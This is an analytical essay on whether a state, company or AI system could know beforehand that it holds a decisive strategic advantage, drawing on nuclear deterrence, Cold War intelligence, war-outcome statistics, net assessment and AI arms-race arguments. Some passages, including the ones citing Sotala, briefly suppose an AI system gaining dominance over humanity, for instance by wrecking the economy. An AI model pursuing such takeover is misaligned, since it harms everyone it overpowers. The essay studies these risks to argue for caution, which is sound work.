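# Whether any actor could know it holds a decisive strategic advantage

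## What a claim of decisive advantage asserts

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for its holder to dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machines that would far outperform people at almost all intellectual work, and writers on AI and international security have since adopted it. The holder, or "actor", might be a state, an alliance, a company or an AI system. The idea predates the term. In the early Cold War, when only the United States had usable atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, several senior American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, as the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*.

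Whether an actor could know that it holds a decisive advantage matters most before war, coercion or sabotage has tested that advantage. An actor that wrongly believes it has one might start a nuclear war, expecting little harm to itself.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain this advantage. It documents the view with quotations from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors. These writers draw different conclusions. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to gain the advantage first, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to lead, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to it.

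### The definition and its narrower forms

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted by Sytsma (2026) in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The definition depends on what the holder could do to everyone else, so no particular lead in chips, software or missiles meets it automatically. The power to destroy is not enough either, since Russia could devastate the United States but could not govern it. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also distinguishes destruction from domination, and adds that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.

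*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. The definition comes from a forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not confer such an advantage.

Other writers use narrower concepts. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a decisive military advantage over states that lack superintelligence, which has two conditions. Military capability has to jump very fast, because advantage is relative and gradual improvement would give other states time to build the same thing. The jump also has to break a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, treats the second condition on its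 own and calls it "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation. Sytsma's own concept, decisive economic advantage, is a self-reinforcing lead in AI and its deployment that eventually leaves the follower with no policy that could restore the balance. The gap could become enormous (Sytsma's threshold for severe cases is a hundredfold difference in income), yet the poorer side might still have working missiles.

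All the military versions depend on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calls it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. If the victim's surviving weapons would destroy the attacker's cities, striking first gains the attacker nothing. Deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would survive, and states spend heavily to protect them. They hide submarines, whose deterrent value, as OpenAI notes in a 2026 paper, depends on how hard they are to detect. They also move launchers around on trucks, bury missiles in hardened silos, and prepare to fire on warning of an attack. According to a commentary from LawAI, American weapons are also off any network, so nobody can hack them directly. In Pimpale's analysis, deterrence requires leaders who can and would order retaliation,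 weapons that survive to carry it out, and damage that the attacker minds. An attacker who removes any one of these, for instance by killing the leadership or building a missile defence that stops the retaliation, has defeated the deterrent.

Writers also disagree over whether the definition should include the will to use the advantage. Bostrom separates the two, as does Sytsma, who treats dominance as a capacity distinct from the political intent to exercise it. Pimpale objects that a method an actor would never use can hardly count, and so requires "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. His example is an engineered disease that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few, which a terrorist group might accept but a democracy could not. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, makes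 a similar point about AI systems. An AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi could use methods that an AI that valued living people would rule out, and would need less ability to prevail.

A state can have a power it declines to use, so distinguishing capacity from intent is useful. But the two can't be fully separated. How much retaliation is "unacceptable" depends on who would suffer it and how much they care, so a claim to hold a decisive advantage is always partly a claim about the holder.

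### Superiority without compliance

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a plan to the United Nations for the international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Stalin saw that the Western countries could outvote his side on the Security Council and that the plan would have secured American dominance for a generation. The Soviet Union kept working on a bomb and first tested one in 1949. The United States had a large lead in the most important weapon but did not get its way on that weapon's future.

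One reply is that Washington never really tried, because it asked but did not threaten. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, JoshuaFox argued that an unscrupulous America could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Lumifer doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few more cities might only have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. KatjaGrace added that even if the whole country could have done it, a small group inside the bomb project could not have.

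Restraint was certainly part of the explanation. Pimpale quotes Eisenhower's objection to a preventive war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." But restraint does not settle whether the capacity existed. Lumifer's remark that nobody can falsify alternate history applies to both commenters, because the contest never took place. Even with seventy years of hindsight, people could not agree on who would have won.

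### Having, believing and knowing

If JoshuaFox was right, the United States held a decisive advantage in 1946, but its government lacked the grounds to claim it. An actor has a decisive advantage if it would in fact prevail over everyone else, and it believes it has one if the people who advise and decide for it think so. To know it has one, the actor needs both the advantage and the belief, along with good grounds, meaning evidence that would have looked different had the belief been false. A general who wins after his staff has told him only what he wants to hear had the advantage and believed in it, but he did not know it, because his staff would have told him the same thing if he had lacked the advantage.

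An actor can keep believing it has an advantage after losing it. In 1949 filters on British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic test, but Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes senior American officials who would not accept that the atomic monopoly was over until they had seen further intelligence.

An actor can also hold a decisive advantage without believing it does. The Spaniards who landed in Mexico in 1519 carried diseases to which they were largely immune and the Aztecs were not. One reader in KatjaGrace's group called these accidental biological weapons, and another noted that local rebels joined the invaders in large numbers. The group argued at length over whether this amounted to a decisive advantage, and the question remains open. But it seems safe to say that Cortés could not have counted disease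 among his assets when he set out. Something similar could happen with AI. The Modern War Institute article suggests that superintelligence is unlikely to have an equivalent to the aircraft filters, and people might recognise it only some time after it existed.

The belief that a decisive advantage is attainable can affect what states do even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. Patell and Guest worry that an adversary that thinks the United States is about to gain the advantage may attack to prevent it, even if the advantage was never technically possible. They also note that an adversary may doubt that the advantage can exist, that the United States is on course for it, or that Washington would use it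 to threaten other countries' survival. An actor assessing its own position can set aside the doubt about intentions, but it shares the other two with its adversaries.

### Five statements in one claim

To know that it holds a decisive advantage, an actor has to know several things at once.

1. The capability works. The interceptor, the submarine-tracking network or the malicious software does in real use, at full scale, what its makers expect. Critics whom Pimpale summarises point out that a new weapon may need energy and physical experiments that no amount of intelligence replaces, that it may fail outside the laboratory, and that armed forces may struggle to absorb it.

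2. It works against this rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the point for AI: a very advanced system might be decisive against competitors who have today's AI and yet fall short against competitors only slightly behind. The EA Forum entry offers a longer view, in which a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now.

3. It works against all rivals at once. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes the nuclear version as disabling every other state's arsenal simultaneously. Taking them in turn is hardly an option, since an attack on one would put all the others on alert.

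4. No unacceptable retaliation survives. Patell and Guest treat this as a battery of demanding technical conditions. In the summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a strike that destroys 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal still leaves the United States facing vast costs.

5. The result lasts. The American atomic monopoly ran for four years. Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect to catch up in AI, or to gain some other strength, and so may regard even a real advantage as temporary.

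The fourth statement combines several requirements. Pimpale writes that for a disarming strike to succeed, the attacker must do all of the following: prevent a launch on warning, find and destroy both the submarines and the mobile launchers, destroy all the silos, intercept whatever gets through, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Requiring all of these is slightly too strict, because by his own account of missile defence, an attacker with better interceptors can miss more launchers and still succeed.

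Sotala argues that if attack is easier than defence, an AI system might need only a modest edge in one ability, such as biological warfare, with no great superiority elsewhere. That would make the first two statements on the list easier to satisfy, but it would help less with the others. Sotala also requires that an AI that wrecks the human economy be able to run the power plants afterwards.

### What the conjunction does to confidence

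Suppose the five statements are independent, so that learning whether one is true reveals nothing about the others. An adviser who is 90% sure of each statement should then be only about 59% sure that all five are true (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To be 90% sure of the whole claim, the adviser would need to be about 98% sure of each statement. Even 90% confidence in a single statement can be hard to reach. If the rivals are Russia and China, and the attacker gives itself a 95% chance against each, the same calculation puts its chance of succeeding against both at about 90%.

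The 59% is an illustration, not an estimate, because real statements are not independent. The general rule is to multiply the chance of the first statement by the chance of the second given that the first is true, and so on. A breakthrough in sensors that exposes Russian submarines would probably expose Chinese ones too, which would raise the later factors above 90%. Other links between statements lower the later factors. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use from those that rivals could neutralise if they learned of them. For the second kind, every realistic trial makes it more certain that the weapon works, but less certain that it will work against a rival who has noticed the trial.

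Without any assumption about such links, the chance that five statements at 90% are all true is somewhere between 50% and 90%. It is 50% if the five 10% chances of failure never overlap, and so add up, and 90% if they overlap completely, so that one shared error makes all five statements false. The 90% is less reassuring than it looks, because five confident judgements that all rest on one belief about where the enemy's submarines are should count as only one judgement.

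One objection is that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough parts, but the number of parts makes no difference if the conditional probabilities are right. A better objection is that an actor may have more than one route to dominance. Pimpale lists eight, among them a disarming nuclear strike, drone swarms, cyberweapons and the capture of industry. If two independent routes each had a 59% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 83%. The routes are unlikely to be independent, though, because they all have to get past the same retaliatory forces, and a submarine that survives one attack may well survive another. The 83% is also the chance that at least one of the routes would work, whereas an actor has to pick one and may get only one try.

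## Why the deciding facts cannot be observed before a contest

An actor that may get only one try will want to check beforehand whether it holds a decisive advantage. Some of the facts it needs already exist but are hidden, because a rival conceals them or nobody has noticed them. For example, a rival has a definite number of missile launchers tonight, and better spying could in principle reveal it. Other facts are unsettled, meaning they are not determined until the contest happens. Spying cannot reveal how a rival's leader will respond to losing an army, because the leader does not know either.

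An actor can sometimes predict a fact that is not yet settled. For example, it can expect most countries to shoot at an invader without spying on them. But it cannot check such a prediction in advance by observation, as it could a guess about a hidden fact, and the prediction is only as good as the record of similar cases behind it.

### Concealed forces and unnoticed weaknesses

States hide their forces partly to protect them and partly to strengthen their bargaining position. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, under very broad conditions, two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to a costly and risky fight. One of his two explanations for why they fail is that each has private information about its capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may gain from seeming stronger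 than it is, or from hiding a strength it means to use, so what a rival displays is poor evidence of what it has.

Even equipment in plain view can be misjudged. Holmes (2020) recalls in *Article Review 145* how the strategist Edward Luttwak compared Cold War navies. Soviet designers mounted missiles, guns and antennae on the decks of their warships, while American designers stored missiles in silos inside the hull, so the better ships looked less impressive. Luttwak called advanced weapons "black boxes" in peacetime. Holmes thinks the same of China's newer destroyers, which look like American ones but may or may not perform as well.

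Concealment sometimes fails. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet nuclear missile submarines with great success and kept this secret. A Soviet planner who counted those submarines as a secure deterrent would have been wrong about the Soviet Union's own forces. The United States later learned to find mobile missiles on land as well, according to a review by the scholarly forum ISSF of research into Cold War intelligence.

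An actor's own weaknesses can be as well hidden from it as a rival's launchers. In 2023, investigators discovered that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) cites the case to illustrate how little states know about what their competitors know, but it also bears on what a state knows about itself. An American official listing the country's strengths in 2022 might have counted as secure some networks that Chinese hackers could already enter. A search that finds no intruder is reassuring only if it would have detected one, and for years American searches had missed these intruders.

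Governments also keep facts from their own officials. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long describe in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) how the United States protects its most sensitive weapons with "special access programs", each open to only a few people. Few officials can see both the Pentagon's secret programmes and those of the intelligence agencies, and those few are senior and busy. Even in classified war games, many players learn only that a secret weapon exists and must trust that it will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". The people who know what a weapon does may never talk to those who know what it would face.

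### What only the event settles

In 1940 the Allies expected something like the trench warfare of the First World War, and most German planners also expected a long war of attrition. Germany's quick victory over France astonished both sides. Better spying could have improved their estimates of men and tanks, but it would not have revealed how well each army would use them. Scholars of land warfare have long argued that this skill matters as much as equipment. An army that disperses, uses cover, coordinates its infantry with its artillery and keeps reserves can survive very heavy fire. Without these skills, an army may lose modern equipment very quickly, as Iraq did in 1991. Counting weapons therefore overrates armies like Iraq's and underrates armies like North Vietnam's.

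A military's skill is partly hidden. Observers can watch exercises, and spies can find out how many hours pilots fly, but it remains uncertain whether a brigade that manoeuvres well in training will still do so after losing its radios and commander.

Some of a rival's countermeasures already exist in secret, and others do not exist yet. After John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy told Moscow that Soviet submarines were being followed, the Soviet Union built missiles with much longer range and stationed the submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. Long describes this change in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast episode from the journal *International Security*. Even the best spy in Moscow could hardly have reported this response a few years earlier, since the Soviets did not yet know that they needed one.

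The will to resist is even harder to observe in advance. Vladimir Putin expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to be over within weeks, according to Lehmann's *The Paradoxes of War*. A population's willingness to fight depends partly on opinions it already holds, which a good survey might uncover, and partly on what happens in the first days, such as whether the leader flees, the capital holds, or help arrives.

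Outside help alone can reverse the expected outcome of a war. In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut studied 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. States that started a war when they were at least three times stronger than their target won 72% of the 30 wars that no other country later joined, and 25% of the eight that others did join. Eight wars are too few for the exact percentage to mean much, but in five of them another country joined the target's side, and the initiator won none of those five. An actor that hopes to dominate everyone has to forecast what every bystander will do.

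The first use of an untried weapon involves both hidden and unsettled facts. A faulty fuse is a hidden fact, and a test firing will expose it. How the weapon performs at full scale against people trying to defeat it is unsettled. Drexler lists weapons whose effectiveness, failures or tactical results surprised people in war, including tanks, chemical weapons and machine guns in the First World War, strategic bombing and radar in the Second, and small drones recently. Testing the parts reduces the uncertainty, but some operations, most obviously a disarming nuclear strike, cannot be rehearsed.

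### War as a measurement of power

Generalizing from such surprises, the historian Geoffrey Blainey describes war in *The Causes of War* (1973) as "a dispute about the measurement of power". In peacetime, governments hold conflicting estimates of their strength, and when the estimates are too far apart, diplomacy fails. France and Prussia both went to war in 1870 fairly confident of winning. Fighting then produces what Blainey calls a "neat ledger of power", on which winner and loser agree. His evidence is that decisive wars, such as the Napoleonic Wars, tended to lead to long periods of peace, while the inconclusive wars of the eighteenth century led to short ones. He quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote in 1904 that exact knowledge of comparative strength would be the best way to prevent a war, but that often only the war can supply it.

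*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's bargaining theory to AI, describes a hypothetical country called Strongland with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. Suppose that they dispute something worth 100 and that each would lose 10 by going to war. If both accept the 80% figure, Strongland expects 70 from fighting and Weakville expects 10, so both prefer any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 to war. If Weakville instead thinks it has an even chance, it expects 40 from fighting and will not concede more than 60, but Strongland wants at least 70, so they fight.

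Past wars give a less clear record of relative strength than Blainey suggests. He lists the First World War among the most decisive wars of the last three centuries, but Lehmann, who admires his theory, calls Germany's defeat in 1918 indecisive in a review of the book's latest edition and blames that indecisiveness for the war that followed. Blainey himself says that agreement about relative strength rarely lasted a generation, because memories faded, alliances shifted, armies reorganised and technology changed. According to the Hoover Institution's review of the book, he names seven factors behind judgements of relative strength. Only one is military strength and the ability to apply it, and the others include how outside countries will behave, how united each side is, and the leaders' personalities.

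One objection is that plenty of wars were lopsided and looked it beforehand. Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined 200 conflicts between 1800 and 2003 in which one side had at least five times the material power of the other. He measured power by multiplying the size of the armed forces by the population, and halved the stronger side's score to allow for its commitments elsewhere. The stronger side won 71.5% of these conflicts. In Lindley and Schildkraut's data, strong initiators did best in wars that stayed one against one, winning 76% of 25. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, found that democracies win about 80% of the wars they fight, and argue that this is partly because they are better at picking wars they can win, which they could not do if nobody could see anything in advance.

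Peacetime judgement may also be better than these figures imply, because when the result is obvious to both sides, the weaker one usually gives way and there is no war to count. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that anything both sides can know beforehand goes into the settlement, so whether rational states fight must depend on things that neither they nor researchers can observe in advance. He compares this to a poker game in which each player always holds the same cards. Everyone would soon learn who had the winning hand, and the losers would stop betting. His argument is about whether a war breaks out, not who would win it, but it implies that the wars in the data are disproportionately those whose outcome was in doubt.

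Blainey's claim is too strong if it means that peacetime estimates are worthless, but a weaker form of it still gives an actor reason to doubt that it holds a decisive advantage. A success rate of 76% is far below the roughly 98% that each of the five statements in a claim of decisive advantage would need if they were independent. Success rates also change over time. The stronger sides in Arreguin-Toft's data won 88.2% of their conflicts between 1800 and 1849 but 48.8% between 1950 and 1999, so a strategist in 1950 who relied on the oldest part of the record would have been badly misled. Arreguin-Toft argues that the interaction of the two sides' strategies matters more than their relative power at the start, and that interaction is still unsettled before the contest.

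Some of the difficulty in predicting who will win a contest comes from poor measurement, and better measures would reduce it. The usual measure of relative military power is the capability ratio, one side's share of the two sides' combined resources. In the replication data for *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Kenkel and Carroll report that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end, and that a measure they built with machine learning does better.

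Individuals sometimes foresee what governments miss. In the 1890s Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, published a six-volume study predicting that the next great war would be long and murderous, with soldiers digging trenches along enormous fronts. Lehmann notes that policymakers ignored him and that most military experts expected a short war. Bloch was right, but a government in 1914 had no test that could have shown that he was right and the experts who disagreed with him were wrong. He had also predicted what the war would be like rather than who would win it.

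### Why proof can spoil the weapon

If talk and appearances are unreliable, an actor might try to prove its superiority with a demonstration, but this could ruin the kind of weapon that Pimpale singled out, one that rivals can neutralise if they learn of it. Green and Long call these weapons clandestine capabilities. For instance, a cyberattack that exploits a flaw in the enemy's software may be useless once the enemy fixes the flaw.

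*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Green and Long, argues that a state in a long peacetime competition can safely reveal a secret capability if it has other ways to achieve the same effect and its rival would be slow to counter it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Washington released intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to expose Moscow's lies. The United States had other sources, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. A state has the most reason to hide a capability that it cannot replace and that its rival can easily counter. Green and Long's example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme, known from East German intelligence sources, to disrupt Soviet military command and control, including control of strategic nuclear forces. The United States gave no hint of it, but the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses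 it targeted in the mid-1980s anyway.

In the framework's terms, a capability that lets one actor dominate all the others is almost by definition one it cannot replace. If rivals could quickly fix the weakness it exploits, the actor has to keep the capability secret, and so can't test it in realistic conditions. Holmes points out that a completely secret weapon tends to underperform because its users never practise with it in those conditions, and that it might not work at all. He cites the American admiral Bradley Fiske, who observed a century ago that only an expert user gets full value from a fighting machine. So the more an actor hides the weapon to protect the first statement in its claim, the less it knows about whether that statement is true.

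A state can sometimes escape the dilemma. After the Walker ring's betrayal, the United States spent years rebuilding its ability to find Soviet submarines, and in the 1980s its admirals discussed that ability openly, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets could not build truly quiet submarines even if they knew what the problem was. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. This is the best case for the view that a lead can be both real and visible, but the Americans were still forecasting what Soviet industry could do.

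Deception can also get around this problem, at least for a time. The United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false details about how. In 1988 the CIA reported that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. But a rival that knows only the effect can still take general precautions. For example, it can build more launchers without knowing how an adversary is finding them.

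Long says in the *International Security* podcast that showing a capability during a crisis often gains a state little, because the rival can back down, fix the weaknesses it has just learned about, and reopen the dispute two years later. In an all-out war, states use the capabilities they have, but by then the contest has started.

### What a limited trial would prove

An actor could accept some exposure and run a limited trial. The least exposed option is to test the weapon on its own territory against copies of the rival's equipment. The copies reflect what the actor believes about the rival, so the test includes any mistakes in those beliefs. It can show that a weapon fails, but a success gives little information about features of the real target that the actor has not noticed.

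Repeating the trial gives limited assurance. Ruling out a failure rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence takes about 150 independent trials without a failure (0.98^149 is just under 0.05). An actor might manage that for one component on a private testing range, but not for operations against a real rival, who would notice. And if the trials use a wrong model of an enemy radar, all 150 successes share the same error.

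A small operation against the real rival is better evidence, though often ambiguous. Green and Long discuss alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If a missile then fails, the attacker has to work out whether it would have failed anyway, while the North Koreans look for the cause. If they find it, the attacker loses the capability. Similarly, finding and following one submarine shows that the method works on a boat that went where the searchers could find it, but not whether it works on the boats they never found, which are the ones that matter.

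Beating a weaker third party is the most dramatic kind of trial, but observers can easily read too much into it. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 showed what precise weapons and skilled crews could do to a well-equipped army that used its forces badly. It gave much less evidence of what they could do to an opponent that knew how to disperse and hide. In 1973 Arab forces used guided missiles to inflict heavy losses on Israeli tanks, and commentators declared the tank finished. By the mid-1990s people were calling the American M1 tank invincible. Each time, observers drew a general conclusion about a weapon from a result against one opponent. Beating a third party that has no nuclear weapons also cannot show whether the victor would escape nuclear retaliation.

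An actor could instead test its position by making a demand and seeing whether rivals comply, but their response shows what they believe about who would win. Holmes describes peacetime naval rivalry as a contest of impressions, in which a fleet "wins" by persuading others that it would have won the battle. By Luttwak's account, the Soviet fleet could have won that contest and still lost an actual battle. A rival might likewise give way to an actor that would have lost, or refuse one that would have won.

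### Drexler's layers of uncertainty

Drexler applies several of these difficulties to AI. He concludes that no actor can have "high, justifiable confidence today" in winning an AI arms race, and that leading powers should therefore move towards cooperation.

Experts disagree about what current AI can do, and even more about what the next systems will do, because research follows many lines, some of them secret, and new algorithms keep undermining forecasts based on computing power. AI increasingly automates its own development, which speeds up progress and makes its direction harder to foresee. States do not know what their competitors know, and secrecy at home keeps their policy analysts from knowing everything their own side knows. Nobody can predict how these uncertainties will change, since a breakthrough in surveillance might remove one while a new AI capability adds another. Governments,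 and offices within one government, also interpret the same uncertainty differently, so what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other.

Even if a state knew it had the better AI, it would still have to turn that AI into military superiority. Drexler notes that systems that excel in controlled settings often fail against an adversary, that both sides would adapt during the fighting, and that a war between AI-equipped forces might involve weapons and tactics nobody knows yet.

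More information would affect these layers very differently. A perfect spy in every rival laboratory and ministry would remove most of an actor's uncertainty about what its competitors know. Drexler calls this uncertainty "intractable", which seems too strong. The Walker ring told Moscow how vulnerable its submarines were, and the Farewell Dossier, a set of documents obtained by French intelligence, revealed most of the KGB's collection of Western technology. But even an actor with perfect spies would lack proof that they were as good as they seemed.

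People can disagree about what existing AI systems can do or about what an untried training method will achieve. Tests and spying can reduce uncertainty about existing systems, but they cannot reveal the result of an untried method, because no laboratory knows it yet. Research will settle that question, possibly before any contest, but the actor cannot schedule the discovery. The automation of AI research mainly affects how long an answer stays useful. If Blainey is right that a war's record of relative power rarely stayed accurate for a generation, an inventory of rival AI systems could be out of date much sooner.

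About half of the ten short-term uncertainties Drexler lists concern present facts, such as what an adversary has built or stolen and whether one's own AI infrastructure is vulnerable to a decisive cyberattack. The others concern the future, including what countermeasures AI will make possible and whether a rival would attack first to stop an opponent from taking a decisive lead. Perfect spying would resolve most of the uncertainties about the present but only improve predictions about the future.

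The layer about changing uncertainty weakens Drexler's case in one respect. He describes the uncertainty surrounding AI as persistent and reliable, and wants states to build a strategy on it. Yet he also says that nobody can confidently expect the uncertainties to resolve or not to resolve, which means nobody can count on them to last. He also grants that the gap between two sides could grow so large that it "might become clear" which one would have the advantage. His argument therefore supports doubt during the race better than it supports the claim that an actor could never know. An actor could also be sure of winning without answering every question on his list, because a big enough lead would make some of the answers irrelevant.

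Drexler replies that such clarity would itself be dangerous, because the losing side could see it too. A government that thought it was about to lose everything might turn to nuclear weapons. His example is nuclear explosions high above the sea off an enemy's coast, which would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly harming people. A desperate government might gamble that its enemy would respond with a similar strike and not escalate further. Whether any government would take that gamble is unsettled, and the question matters more as the lead becomes clearer.

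## Net assessment and combat models

Governments have to estimate where they stand before a contest begins. Besides spying, the United States has used two methods to compare itself with a rival. Net assessment describes both sides' strengths, weaknesses and trends to diagnose the competition between them. A combat model uses equations or a computer simulation to predict an outcome from forces and assumptions. Andrew Marshall, who largely shaped net assessment, thought that calculation alone gave incomplete answers.

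### Marshall's objection to counting forces

Marshall (1966), then an analyst at RAND, argued in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* that a country has military power only in relation to a particular opponent, in a war that starts in a particular way and place. He thought it meant little to call the American forces of 1966 more powerful than those of 1960, because other countries had been arming too.

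Which of two countries can keep the larger force in the field depends on the location as well as their total forces, because armies need supplies. Marshall described an attempt to draw lines on a map of Asia showing how many units the United States and China could each support at a given distance from their bases. The line where the two were equal ran deep inside the continent, even near India's northern border, where many people assumed that China had the upper hand.

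He also doubted that military power is transitive, meaning that if A can beat B and B can beat C, then A can beat C. Suppose country A has a navy that can starve the island country B, B can shoot down C's bombers and bomb C in return, and C has a large army on A's land border. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. These three countries cannot be ranked by power, and A cannot infer its chances against C from its superiority over B. An actor that claims to dominate everyone therefore needs separate evidence about each rival.

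An actor also needs evidence about how its rivals would act together, which is harder to get. Marshall warned against adding up the forces of an alliance, because its members differ in training, equipment and interests and may coordinate badly. He thought analysts were far from able to answer questions about how alliances would behave in war.

Most published comparisons avoided these problems by listing forces and budgets. Marshall cited the yearly survey by the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which gave each country's troops, divisions, ships and budget and left readers to judge the balance. Readers of such lists tend to assume that equal forces have equal power. Marshall's counterexample was the German victory over France and Britain in 1940. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) adds that the Allies had more troops overall but fewer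 in the sector where the Germans broke through. The totals were misleading because they left out where the forces were and how well each side would use them.

Analysts who went beyond listing each side's forces usually assumed, to make the arithmetic feasible, that both sides would handle their forces equally well. Marshall objected that real wars are full of human error, misguided doctrine and "stodgy planning", and that analysts needed a way to predict results while allowing for the usual amount of each.

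Marshall found an implicit estimate of power in the way armed forces plan. When a rival buys bombers, planners tend to buy bombers, even if air defences would serve them better. He thought armed forces match their rivals because this spares them the uncertain work of calculating how a war would go. A state that pulls ahead in every category it chose to match knows only that it leads in those categories.

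Marshall was even more pessimistic about long-range forecasts. Most of a defence budget goes to continuing old programmes, so a rival's forces change slowly and analysts can forecast them a few years ahead. Beyond four or five years, he argued, a forecast depends on how the rival's military bureaucracy makes decisions, which nobody understood well enough. With a colleague, Joseph Loftus, he had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed after 1945 and concluded that the standard explanations were substantially wrong. Analysts had assumed that Moscow chose its weapons to fit a doctrine, but Soviet military journals were stagnant under Stalin while the Soviet Union was starting its atomic and missile programmes, and the lively doctrinal debates of the mid-1950s accompanied only minimal changes in its forces. Anyone claiming that an advantage will last is making this kind of forecast, usually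 over a longer period.

### How a net assessment proceeds

Marshall left RAND in 1972 for the National Security Council staff and was the Pentagon's director of net assessment from October 1973 until 2015. No textbook on the method existed when Skypek wrote, and practitioners learned it mostly by apprenticeship. Skypek describes four elements, which an analyst can take in any order, and illustrates them with two imaginary neighbours, Green and Orange.

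Trends come first in his account. Green buys new combat aircraft over ten years but cannot afford precision bombs for them until its economy grows quickly. It then buys the bombs, and its position against Orange improves sharply. An analyst looking at any single year's budget would have seen little change. He also has the analyst follow total defence spending, because small yearly increases add up.

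The analyst then studies doctrine, or how each side intends to use what it has. Here that means reading Green's air force doctrine for signs of a shift from defence to attack. Armed services within one country can also differ greatly in how they fight, so the analyst can't assume that all of Green's forces fight the same way.

Next the analyst looks for asymmetries, the areas where one side has a comparative advantage. Green now leads in the air, but Orange is stronger on land and at sea. These differences affect how each side would fight and how each sees the other. Orange might conclude that it has to win on the ground before Green's aircraft can do much damage.

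Finally, the analyst projects the trends into several plausible scenarios, typically twenty to twenty-five years ahead, and examines the balance in each. Marshall's office often did this with wargames. Part of the purpose is to catch "mirror-imaging", the mistake of assuming that a rival sees the world as one does.

Skypek's model outline for a finished assessment covers the political context, trends, each side's perceptions, asymmetries, opportunities and the effect of third countries, and ends with a list of questions that need further work.

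The main difference between net assessment and an ordinary threat assessment is that the analyst studies both sides with equal detachment. Much of the difficulty is in studying one's own side. Skypek reports that armed services do not always want to give a civilian office evidence of their own weaknesses, and that much of the Pentagon's data about itself is imprecise or out of date. When Marshall proposed a national programme in 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that civilians should not be assessing military matters at all.

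### Diagnosis without a verdict

In 1973 Marshall listed the questions he wanted net assessment to answer for senior officials: whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what caused it. He wanted diagnosis and deliberately left out recommendations, and his list did not include the question of who would win.

An incomplete diagnosis of a military rivalry can still be useful. If an analyst finds that a rival's submarines are getting quieter, officials can act on that even if the analyst has missed other trends. But a finding that an actor holds a decisive advantage is useless if it misses the one contingency in which that actor would lose, because a rival that expects to lose in every other contingency will try to bring that one about.

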